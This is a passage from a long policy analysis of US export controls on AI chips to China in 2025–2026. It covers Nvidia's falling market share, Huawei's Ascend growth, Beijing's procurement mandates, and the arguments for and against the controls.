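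Chinese officials said less in public about the H200 than they had about the H20. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times attributed the delay partly to a fear that a flood of American chips would hold back the domestic industry, and said that Beijing had also cited cybersecurity. Liu Chang, the embassy spokesperson quoted in the article, said that China's position had been consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation" of technology and trade, but gave neither reason.

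Eric Xu of Huawei, which sells its own accelerators, made the fullest public argument about reliable supply. He said in September that Chinese accelerators were less powerful than imported ones but that their supply was assured, ServerNews reported. He also said it was obvious to both the government and Huawei that China should make its own chips, and that people in China would not accept a future in which outsiders decided which products they could have.

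Huawei benefits from the argument that Nvidia's supply is unreliable, but a customer with no stake in Huawei could reach the same conclusion. A company planning a data center needs compatible chips for several years, and the US had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within four months. The company could reasonably buy a slower chip to avoid being cut off again, even if no official told it to.

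### Procurement, subsidies and domestic supply

Import restrictions limit what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, while procurement rules guarantee customers for Chinese chips. In *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, April 2026), Reuters described Beijing as pushing government agencies and companies towards domestic products. Reuters had already reported the firmest measure in November 2025, when it said regulators had told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

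By mid-August 2026, China had also put domestic AI chips on its "secure and reliable" procurement list for the first time and drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centers with 80% Chinese silicon, according to headlines at Tom's Hardware. In early September, the industry ministry published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips or more and for more work to make them compatible with domestic processors, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). This plan came too late to affect shipments in the first half of the year.

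Subsidies make Chinese chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting the electricity bills of large data centers by up to half if they used domestic chips. Chinese chips generally need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the subsidies offset part of that disadvantage. It is not known how many sales the subsidies have moved from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers.

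Chinese suppliers also had more to sell. Nine of the eleven that IDC tracked increased their shipments. Huawei's Liao Heng said software had been the main obstacle for the company's Ascend chips. Two years earlier, according to him, CUDA, the Nvidia programming software that ties developers to its chips, had an overwhelming advantage. He said new compiler languages had since reduced that advantage by letting programmers write code without tailoring it to one company's chip. In late September DeepSeek released free software components for Ascend, which should help other developers switch.

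The shortage of computing power also helped Chinese chipmakers. In May 2026 managers at Biren, a smaller Chinese chip designer, told an investor conference that cloud companies were open to testing new domestic chips because they couldn't meet demand for computing power. Tencent executives said in June that they would bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of the year.

Some of this growth would have happened without any push from Beijing. But when a state-funded data center that is barred from buying Nvidia chips buys from Huawei or one of its Chinese competitors, IDC's figures include the sale without showing whether the data center would have chosen the same supplier freely. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which covers a TrendForce forecast from August 2026, attributes the decline of Nvidia and AMD in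 China to both American controls and Beijing's mandates.

### How much of Nvidia's loss went to Huawei

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 and its year-on-year changes show roughly who gained the units that Nvidia lost. Huawei's 2025 figure is a minimum because IDC's count is reported only as "more than 300,000".

| Supplier | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
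| Nvidia | about 1.21 million | 678,000 | −533,000 |
| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 | less than +272,000 |
| All others | at most about 400,000 | 758,000 | at least about +350,000 |
| Whole market | about 1.9 million | 2.008 million | about +100,000 |

Huawei's gain equals at most 51% of Nvidia's loss. The other suppliers, which are mostly Chinese but include AMD, together gained more units than Huawei did.

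The results behind the total were also uneven. Alibaba's T-Head, the second-largest Chinese supplier, shipped 133,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. That is almost exactly half of the 265,000 that Tom's Hardware gives for all of 2025, so T-Head's shipments grew little, if at all, from its average half-year in 2025.

Nvidia's market share fell from about 64% in the first half of 2025 to 34% because it sold fewer chips and its competitors sold more. Its shipments fell from 1.21 million to 678,000, while its competitors' combined shipments rose from about 690,000 to 1.33 million. Either change alone would have lowered Nvidia's share by about 15 percentage points, to 48% if only its competitors' shipments had changed (1.21 ÷ (1.21 + 1.33)) or 49% if only its own had.

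This division assumes that competitors would have sold as many chips whatever Nvidia did. That is a reasonable assumption for Huawei in the actual 2026 market, because it could not meet demand and would probably have sold nearly everything it made even if Nvidia had shipped somewhat more. On this view, production capacity limited Huawei's sales while the two governments limited Nvidia's, and neither company took many orders from the other. But the shortage came partly from the restrictions on Nvidia. If enough Nvidia chips of every kind had been on sale, Chinese suppliers would have had to compete on speed, price and software, and they might not have sold all 1.33 million of their chips.

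The 200,000 H200s that Beijing agreed to let in would equal only 38% of the sales Nvidia lost in China over the half-year, and the 20,000 delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August equal about 4%. Because the H200 is much more powerful than the H20, these chips would replace a larger share of the lost computing power.

Nvidia's shipments in China were probably already falling in the second half of 2025. Tom's Hardware published a table showing that 4 million accelerators were shipped there in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei. The article credits the table to TrendForce, but the figures are probably IDC's, because they give Chinese companies 41% of the market, the same share that Khaleej Times reports from IDC. If so, Nvidia shipped about 990,000 accelerators in the second half of 2025, about 220,000 fewer than in the first half, and its shipments fell by another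 310,000 in the first half of 2026.

The larger drop came after Beijing began discouraging purchases, but also after customers had more time to use up old stock and Huawei had expanded. The timing therefore does not show that Beijing caused the drop.

### Nvidia's share without US controls

Jensen Huang says Nvidia would still dominate in China if there had been no controls. He points to its 95% share before the controls, when it was "competing just fine", as ABC News quotes him. The same article mentions smuggling cases, which suggest that some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips enough to break the law for them. Nvidia also still led in training the most advanced models in July 2026, according to Li.

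The opposing argument is that China had decided to replace foreign chips long before October 2022 and would have pushed Nvidia out whatever Washington did. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set a goal of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. On this view, even if the US had let Nvidia sell freely, Chinese officials would have used the same procurement rules and import approvals against it once Chinese chips were good enough.

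Neither argument fits the figures well. If China's policy alone was enough to reduce Nvidia's sales, it is hard to explain why Nvidia still had around 95% of the market in 2022, eight years after the fund began. ABC News dates the rush to self-sufficiency to 2019, when the United States cut off Huawei, which suggests that American restrictions made a slow policy urgent.

Huang's version holds only if Chinese suppliers would have stayed very small. Competitors shipped 1.33 million accelerators in the first half of 2026. To hold 95% of the market against them, Nvidia would have needed to ship about 25 million in those six months, more than twelve times the size of the whole market. It could have kept that share only if most of the competing chips had never been made or sold. That might have been true of some of them, but Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei had all started designing AI chips before 2022,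 and large American cloud companies also design their own, though no export controls force them to.

How much Nvidia could have sold in China without US controls also depends on which controls are removed. The best case for Nvidia removes only the chip controls of 2022 and later, and keeps the earlier measures against Huawei and the equipment controls. Nvidia could then have sold its best products against a competitor short of factory capacity. With no US measures at all, Huawei could have kept using TSMC and might have had a strong and plentiful Ascend chip years earlier. Nvidia would then have faced less political hostility but a much better competitor.

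Nvidia's sales in China barely recovered after Washington lifted its limits on the H20 and H200, because Beijing held back. This seems to support the view that China would have excluded Nvidia anyway, since sales should have recovered if American limits had been the main obstacle.

But Beijing made this choice after Washington had cut off Huawei and blocked sales to China of the A800 and H800, and then the H20. ServerNews writes that the H20 ban prompted Beijing's emergency measures, and Xu's argument for domestic chips was about who decides whether China can buy chips. Officials who had never lost access to foreign chips might have judged the risk differently. Beijing's refusal is consistent with both a plan that predated the controls and a reaction to them, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

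Older evidence has the same defect. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20, so the campaign did not begin with Lutnick or Washington's April 2025 ban on the chip. By then, though, the United States had been restricting AI chips for two years. Before October 2022, Nvidia could sell its best chips in China and Beijing let companies buy them, but no Chinese supplier could yet have replaced them in large numbers. Neither period shows what Beijing would have done if Huawei had been a capable supplier and Nvidia a reliable one.

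The easing of July 2026 hints at how officials weigh the two. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng that China might allow the H200 because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon. Other analysts called the move a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a shortage of chips for training while Chinese companies developed better ones. If Beijing had followed the same approach without US controls, Nvidia would probably have kept most of the market while Chinese factories fell short, and lost share as they caught up. Its share in early 2026 would then have been well above 34% but below 95%.

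China may not need those imports for long. On 8 October 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that China would make 45% of its own AI chips in 2026 and 68% in 2027, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. That increase depends on more advanced factory capacity and Chinese-made HBM, which the equipment and memory controls are meant to hold back.

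## The argument that the controls failed

Critics of the chip controls argue that the policy is helping China build the industry that Washington wanted to hold back. Their reasoning runs in six steps:

1. The controls take Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market.
2. Chinese companies still need AI chips, so Huawei gains customers with few other places to go.
3. Huawei spends the revenue on research, and its chips improve.
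4. Developers who work with Ascend every day move their code from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's software.
5. Once the chips and software are good enough, Huawei sells the whole system abroad.
6. American companies lose income, and Washington can no longer threaten China with a cut-off.

Most of this argument is prediction, and it doesn't depend on Huawei already being ahead. Jensen Huang was making it in May 2025, when Nvidia still supplied nearly two thirds of China's accelerators, judging by IDC's figures.

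### Who makes the argument

On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, Huang complained that American companies could no longer sell to China's $50 billion AI market. He added that protecting China's chipmakers from American rivals "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position". The Associated Press story *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports these remarks alongside those he made to Congress in December 2026.

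| Date | Occasion | What Huang said |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Earnings call | Keeping American companies out makes Chinese chipmakers stronger |
| October 2025 | Public remarks | Nvidia's share in China had gone from 95% to zero |
| June 2026 | Associated Press report | Chinese competitors had become "giants" |
| Mid-October 2026 | Interview with Fortune | The opportunity in China is "large and growing", and Nvidia should compete for it |
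| 1 December 2026 | Prepared remarks to two House committees | Restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market |
| 3 December 2026 | Written statement to the Senate Banking Committee | The world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology |

The Fortune interview took place about a month after Eric Xu claimed the lead for Ascend and in the same few weeks as the Reuters report on IDC's count. In the parts that Nusca's *Fortune Tech* (2026) quotes, Huang doesn't mention Huawei. He talks about what Nvidia could offer China and predicts a long-lasting "natural tension" between Washington and Beijing.

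He was more direct on 1 December, when he told the House committees that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He compared this with the earlier contest over mobile networks, saying, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G". He also argued that a ban on all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry faster.

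Two days later, Huang did not name Huawei in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), most of which concerns smuggling and his own conduct. Its two principles on China policy are that the United States gains when other countries build their AI on American technology, and that American customers should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. He also wrote that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

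In December 2026 Huang made the same argument as in May 2025, adding the 5G comparison. The autumn's reports gave him a new example, but the Senate statement doesn't cite Xu's claim or IDC's count, and neither do the House remarks as quoted in the two news stories. IDC's figures would have been awkward for him anyway, since a 34% share for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with his figure of zero.

Nvidia itself wavered on selling to China. In the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement in November, the company announced that it was "no longer shipping" some chips there, including the H200.

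Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, accused him of having "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). His interest is a good reason to check his claims about China, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

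Among officials, Howard Lutnick made the argument most bluntly in July 2025, when he talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler made it more mildly in January 2026, when he said H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Both spoke long before the autumn's market reports. In December the Associated Press wrote that members of the Trump administration backed Huang's argument, but it did not name any.

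Independent analysts have mostly supported only parts of the argument. In June 2026 Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told the Associated Press that Nvidia had "definitely lost significant ground to Huawei". He Hui of the research firm Omdia said that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities", ABC News reported. Both statements fit steps 1 to 3, but neither analyst said in that report that the United States would have done better to keep selling chips to China.

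Policymakers' views of the argument may have changed more than the argument itself. On 25 November 2026, Emily Harding of CSIS said that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). She wanted closer scrutiny of exports because, she said, Chinese companies had obtained leading technology and copied it.

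### Customers for Huawei

Huawei does have something like a protected market. Chinese technology companies placed large orders for the Ascend 950PR while licensing and customs delays held up Nvidia's chips, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. But much of the protection comes from Beijing, which tells state-funded data centers to buy Chinese chips and decides who may import an H200. Those rules would remain even if Washington repealed every chip control. Huang's remedy therefore addresses only the US restrictions, which Washington had already loosened by early 2026.

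His defenders can answer that Beijing put up its barriers in response to Washington's. Xu's complaint in the 界面新闻 transcript about being at the mercy of foreign sellers gives this some support.

Xu, however, does not talk as though the controls helped Huawei. When a reporter asked him in September what he hoped for from the coming meeting between the Chinese and American leaders, he said Chinese companies wanted to coexist peacefully in market competition without government intervention, and did not want to be left unable to buy or sell what they wished, according to the 芯智讯 transcript. A company that welcomed the chip controls would be unlikely to say so. Still, Huawei has reason to mean what Xu said, because the American measures of 2020 cut off its access to TSMC.

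Because Huawei already sells every chip it makes, extra customers can raise its prices but not its output in the short run. Quotes for the 950PR rose by about a third during 2026. Some of that increase probably went to Huawei's suppliers, since Xu said that makers of memory and optical parts were charging high prices because of the shortage. The rest is additional profit. Huawei would have struggled to charge so much if buyers could have had as many Nvidia chips as they liked, so the controls can raise its profits even in a year when they don't increase the number of chips it sells.

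### From revenue to better chips

The Financial Times expects Huawei to earn $12 billion from its Ascend AI chips in 2026. Huawei spent about twice that on research and development in 2024, when its annual report put the total at 179.7 billion yuan (about $25 billion), a fifth of its revenue. Phones and network equipment paid for most of that research.

Revenue from Ascend grew by about $4.5 billion between 2025 and 2026. If Huawei puts a fifth of that into research, as it does with its revenue generally, the increase is roughly $900 million, or under 4% of its 2024 research budget. Huawei could spend all of the new money on chips. But it kept Ascend going after losing access to TSMC, when the product earned little, so it would probably have continued funding it without the Chinese customers that Nvidia lost.

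This step also assumes that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to stay ahead. Nvidia would like the money, but its research does not depend on it. Its data-center business took in $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so it takes in Huawei's $12 billion in about 12 days. Tom's Hardware reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that puts the whole Chinese AI chip market in 2030 below Nvidia's data-center revenue for that one quarter.

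It is also too early to judge the effect of the new revenue from Huawei's chips. Chips take years to design, so the Ascend 950 owes little to sales made in 2026. A fairer test is to compare Huawei's progress with the schedule it published in September 2025, before most of the growth, for the 950, 960 and 970. If the money is speeding up the work, the later chips should arrive early or turn out better than planned. The first sign is neutral at best, since the 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, may slip into early 2027.

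Industry analysts told the Associated Press in June that the 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures". But the 950PR is rated at about half the H200's 16-bit computing power, and is also below the older 910C on that measure. Huawei compensates by using more chips. Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) describes the company as a generation behind on individual chips but able to match or beat its rivals with large clusters. Huawei claimed 6.7 times as much computing power for its Atlas 950 system as Nvidia planned for its NVL144. The Atlas has 8,192 processors and the NVL144 has 144, so each Huawei processor contributes less than an eighth as much as each of Nvidia's.

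Nvidia is also improving its chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia claims its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Huawei has to improve at that pace just to keep the gap from growing.

The revenue argument is stronger when applied to Huawei's suppliers than to its chip designers. Xu said that Huawei ships whatever it can produce and wants its supply chain to expand faster. Large, assured orders for Ascend give Chinese chip factories and memory makers a reason to build new plants, and give banks a reason to lend to them. More sales by Nvidia in China would weaken that incentive. Whether the new plants can get the machines they need depends on the equipment controls, so someone who accepts this argument could still want to keep those controls. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended them to a Senate committee in June 2026 as crucial to America's technological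 lead.

### Moving off CUDA

CUDA ties developers to Nvidia because so much existing code depends on it. An AI researcher typically describes a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, which runs each calculation using a "kernel", a small program tuned for a particular chip. Over nearly two decades, Nvidia and its users have written a vast number of kernels in CUDA. A laboratory that switches to Ascend has to find or write replacements, then track down the errors and slow spots they introduce. Every developer who stays with CUDA adds to the existing code and makes Nvidia's chips more useful to other developers.

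Advocates of sales fear that this process could start to favour Huawei. China has a large share of the world's AI engineers, and if they can't get Nvidia's chips, they will spend their time improving CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. On the May 2025 call, Huang warned against driving half of the world's AI talent to rivals.

Huawei is trying to win over developers. Caixin Global says the company opened CANN's code to outside developers in August 2025, but its September article still described this as a plan, so the release probably came in stages. By September 2026, Huawei wanted Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

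Huawei's Liao Heng credits new compiler languages with weakening CUDA's hold. He said that university researchers had grown up with the convenient combination of PyTorch and CUDA, but newer models break their work into much finer pieces, and code written only in PyTorch no longer runs them efficiently. Leading laboratories therefore write large kernels of their own in the new languages. A laboratory that has to rewrite its kernels anyway loses much less by changing supplier. Liao believes that Huawei is approaching parity, and although he is describing his own product, the mechanism is plausible.

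The change in programming also complicates the argument that the controls failed. On Liao's account, it came from the models themselves, and laboratories with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips would have gone through it too. The change may be weakening America's hold on Chinese developers, but it would not tie them to Huawei, because code that moves easily from CUDA to Ascend can move just as easily to Cambricon's chips or back to Nvidia's.

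Laboratories have had mixed results with Ascend so far. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend for inference. In January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, announced an image-generating model trained entirely on Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek released software components for Ascend in September, which suggests that it did not give up on the chips after 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

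Huawei expects that to change soon. Xu says that model developers have had good results training on 950DT systems and that many models will be trained on them from 2027. A cluster of 256,000 Ascend chips is already being installed and tested. Liao thinks six or seven Chinese laboratories will be working at the frontier within two years, on models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters, compared with about 5 trillion for the largest today. If most of them train on Ascend, this step of the argument will hold for the developers who matter most. For now, it depends on Huawei's forecast for a product the company has barely begun to deliver.

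DeepSeek's experience in 2025 is the best evidence that access to Nvidia chips makes a difference. The company had a reason to use Ascend, struggled with it, and returned to Nvidia because it could. Without that option, its engineers would have had to make Ascend work, and everyone else would have had the fixes sooner. Supporters of the controls can reply that without Nvidia chips, DeepSeek would have had no model for some time.

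### Huawei's sales abroad

Huang's comparison with 5G suggests how a protected home market might lead to exports. Huawei sold huge volumes of network equipment in China, which brought its costs down, and then undercut its rivals around the world. The United States had no big manufacturer to offer as an alternative to Huawei, and spent years persuading its allies to remove Huawei's equipment.

The differences from 5G are at least as striking. Huawei could then get its chips from TSMC and build as much equipment as customers ordered. Today it can't fill its orders in China. A country that doesn't want Huawei's Ascend chips can also buy from Nvidia, the world's leading supplier, whereas one that didn't want Huawei's 5G equipment had to turn to Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung.

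Xu said Huawei had no plans for a general expansion abroad. Asked about reports that Malaysia was considering the 910C for a national AI project, he said Chinese customers with urgent needs come first. Outside China, Huawei supplies only a few buyers who either can't get anything else or insist on having an alternative. He said these buyers were motivated by geopolitics and the ordinary wish for a second supplier, and admitted that Ascend still lagged behind some competitors.

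He also said that supply and demand for AI hardware should come into balance around 2029 worldwide, and perhaps somewhat later in China. If Huawei keeps to its rule until then, it will have few chips for export before the end of the decade. Beijing could overrule it and send Ascend systems to friendly governments while Chinese companies wait. A few showpiece projects would take little of Nvidia's business, though foreign engineers might learn to use CANN from them.

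Huawei's technical standards could spread sooner than its chips. In 2025 the company published the specification of UnifiedBus, the link that joins its processors, and Xu said that more downloads came from Silicon Valley than from anywhere else. He also said that 40 companies in the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry standards group, now support the type of optical connection that Huawei favours. The downloads are weak evidence of adoption, because the specification is free and rivals routinely read each other's documents. The companies' support matters more because it could shape what other manufacturers build, though a company can adopt an optical standard without buying Huawei's Ascend chips.

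### Income and leverage

The last step has two parts, and events in 2026 test the first. Washington licensed the H200, but that alone did not restore Nvidia's lost income. Nvidia earned very little from the chip and, EconoTimes reported, recorded a $0.4 billion charge on it in the first half of its financial year.

In a podcast released on 30 November, Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's. The idea is to "hook" China, he said, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". This leverage works only if Chinese companies become dependent and Washington is willing to cut them off. When Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies responded by testing more domestic chips. Each use of the threat thus weakens the next one. China can also plan for the threat, because an American cabinet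 member has said on television that addiction is the goal.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January 2026, because China is determined to build its own industry either way. He thinks that will take many years, and that selling chips only gives the country a boost in the meantime. In July he said the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both statements predate the autumn's reports, and Amodei has an interest in the matter because Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic.

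### Slower now, faster later

A milder version of the argument is that the controls work at first, depriving China of computing power for some years, but also alarm it into investing so much in its own chips that it ends up further ahead than it would have been without them.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on when the two paths cross. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the controls cut the computing power China adds each year to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Suppose also that without controls the yearly addition would double every year, while with them, thanks to the extra investment, it grows 2.5-fold. The two are equal after *n* years, where

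¼ × 2.5ⁿ = 2ⁿ, so *n* = ln 4 ÷ ln 1.25 ≈ 6.2.

Counting from October 2022, that would be around the end of 2028. If growth under the controls is only 2.2-fold, catching up would take 14.5 years, until 2037. The total stock of chips would take longer to catch up because it includes the years when supply was low. A small difference in how strongly China responds moves the date by most of a decade, and nobody has measured that response.

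Showing that the milder version is right would require knowing how much of China's investment in AI chips was a reaction to American rules and how much Beijing had already planned. The timing of the increased testing of Chinese chips, during the H20 ban in the spring of 2025, shows that it was a reaction. Most of the spending is harder to classify because China's chip fund dates back to 2014. The estimate would also have to subtract what Chinese chipmakers lost because of the American measures. With access to TSMC, Huawei might be selling a better Ascend chip today than domestic investment has produced.

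China's drive for self-reliance did not slacken in the first half of 2026, even though Washington had relaxed the rules. Supporters of the milder version of the argument can reply that Chinese buyers had already learned that American permission could disappear. That may well be true, but it also means that resuming sales would undo little of the damage from the controls.

### Selling older or weaker chips

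Most people on this side of the debate accept some limits on what is sold to China. Huang told the House committees that national security required some limits, and that "within those boundaries" American companies should compete and win. In practice this means selling chips that are a generation or more old, like the H200, or deliberately weakened, like the H20. American customers keep the best hardware, Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA, and Nvidia gets revenue that would have gone to Huawei.

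For that to succeed, the chip on offer has to be good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Ascend but too weak to worry Washington. That range is shrinking. The H20's main attraction was its fast memory, and the 950DT is supposed to match that with several times the computing power. Once the 950DT is available in quantity, few buyers will have a technical reason other than software to choose an H20. The H200 still has faster memory and more computing power than the 950DT. When Huawei catches up with the H200 too, staying just ahead will mean selling Blackwell chips, so Huawei's progress will determine what the United States exports.

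The main reply is that Chinese buyers would use both suppliers. As long as chips are scarce, H200s would add to the Ascend chips in data centers rather than replace them. The roughly 200,000 H200s that Beijing was prepared to admit in July 2026 are rated at a combined 198 exaflops or so at 16 bits. That equals between 43% and 69% of the computing power Huawei shipped in the first half of the year, depending on its mix of chips.

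If all those H200s replaced an equal amount of Huawei computing power, they would displace about 247,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. At an average price of $10,500 per chip, that would cost Huawei $2.6 billion in sales, or around a fifth of its expected AI chip revenue for the year, and China would gain no computing power. If the H200s displaced nothing, Huawei would lose no sales and China would gain the full 198 exaflops. In a market where Huawei sells all it can make, the second outcome is much closer to the truth, though Huawei might have to accept somewhat lower prices.

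An advocate of sales can accept those figures but argue that the real issue is which system the best engineers learn. This argument is strongest for training, where Nvidia is still ahead. A laboratory that trains on H200s in 2027 has less reason to assign its best engineers to Huawei's 950DT. But a laboratory can train on one company's chips and serve its users on another's, as DeepSeek did in 2025, and so keep a team working on each.

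Beijing's terms for the H200 push companies towards that arrangement, because a company that wants the chip has to explain why a Chinese one wouldn't meet its needs. As long as officials enforce that condition, Nvidia gets orders only until Huawei can fill them.

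## The argument that the controls worked

Supporters of the chip controls expected Nvidia to lose most of its Chinese business. Washington wrote the rules to limit China's computing power, and every restricted chip that Nvidia can't deliver lowers its share of the market. Supporters judge the controls by whether Chinese companies can replace the computing power that Nvidia would have sold. Huawei can lead the market and still supply far less computing power than that.

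Suppose that, without controls, Chinese companies would buy 90 Nvidia chips with 10 units of computing power each and 10 Huawei chips with 4 units each. Under the controls, Nvidia can sell only a chip with 2 units, and Huawei sells every chip it can make.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 90 chips × 10 = 900 | 30 chips × 2 = 60 |
| Huawei | 10 chips × 4 = 40 | 50 chips × 4 = 200 |
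| Total computing power | 940 | 260 |
| Huawei's unit share | 10% | 62.5% |

Huawei sells five times as many chips and takes the lead, but China has 72% less computing power than it would have had without the controls. To make up the difference, Huawei would need to sell 220 chips instead of 50.

Nobody can observe the market without controls, and a comparison with the previous year can make the controls look less effective. In IDC's count, Nvidia's total fell by about 533,000 chips and Huawei's rose by at most 272,000. If Nvidia's lost chips were H20s and Huawei's additional ones were 910Cs, China lost about 79 exaflops of new computing power from Nvidia and gained up to 218 from Huawei. Its supply of new computing power probably grew while Nvidia's share fell, so supporters of the controls have to show that it would have grown much faster with Nvidia's best chips on sale.

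Without the controls, China could probably buy more computing power from Nvidia than Huawei can produce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s, a chip it released in 2022, and Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000. China could match Huawei's entire output by buying 4% of Nvidia's. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Chris McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Its share might be lower in 2026 because American companies have greatly increased their spending, but even 10% of Nvidia's output would be the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, or 2.6 times Huawei's output.

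### Former officials, researchers and lawmakers

McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, published his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, after Trump approved sales of the H200. He wrote that Huawei is "evidence that the controls are working" and no reason to loosen them. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he said that a country can combine large numbers of weaker chips, so its supply should be judged by quality multiplied by quantity. He thinks Huawei falls short on both.

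David Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council in Trump's second term, argued around June 2026 that China's best chips were falling further behind America's, "thanks in significant part" to American and allied controls.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has disputed the claim that selling American chips would hold Huawei back. It argued that Huawei cannot meet demand because controls on chipmaking equipment limit Chinese factories, and that Beijing will probably create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington allows companies to sell. The second point fits what Beijing did in 2025 and 2026.

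John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Howard Lutnick in July 2025 to oppose renewed sales of the H20. His letter came more than a year before Eric Xu claimed the lead for Ascend. The statements by McGuire, Feith and the Institute for Progress also predate Xu's claim.

Later work has focused on the American lead in computing power and how to use it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published on 29 October, argued that this lead is America's real advantage over China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes the view of Anthropic and many China hawks that AI systems will soon do much of the work of building their successors. On this view, the United States has limited time to use its lead, and any delay in tightening the controls gives some of it away.

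Supporters of the controls judge them by different tests. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* set two conditions for success: preventing large-scale smuggling, and preventing Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. It also said controls could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. The US has done badly on the first condition, since by Epoch AI's median estimate smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. On the second, Chinese customers now treat Huawei's Ascend chips as a viable alternative, but Huawei can't supply enough of them.

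### What limits the power of an Ascend chip

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints circuits with older machines than TSMC uses, because export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. To draw very fine lines with an older machine, a factory has to print the same layer in several passes. Each pass takes time, adds cost and creates another chance of error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million, roughly twice as many.

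Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but these are harder to make without a flaw. If defects land at random on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its dies, the share of dies that work is roughly

e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. A 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and an Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Take a defect rate of 0.2, purely for illustration. About 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer would supply about 14 complete 910Cs or 40 complete 950s.

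At 16 bits, those 14 chips are rated at about 11 petaflops combined and the 40 at about 20. McGuire saw the 950's lower rating as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips. He may be right about the difficulty, but Huawei can get considerably more computing power out of each wafer by making a weaker chip.

Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027 and again with the 970 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20%. The remaining 3.3-fold improvement (4 ÷ 1.2) would have to come mostly from putting more silicon into each package. That makes failures more expensive, because one bad connection can ruin a package full of working dies and scarce memory.

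Even if it ships on schedule, the Ascend 970 would only come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its Feynman generation. On paper, Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, close to McGuire's forecast of 17.

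### What limits the number of chips

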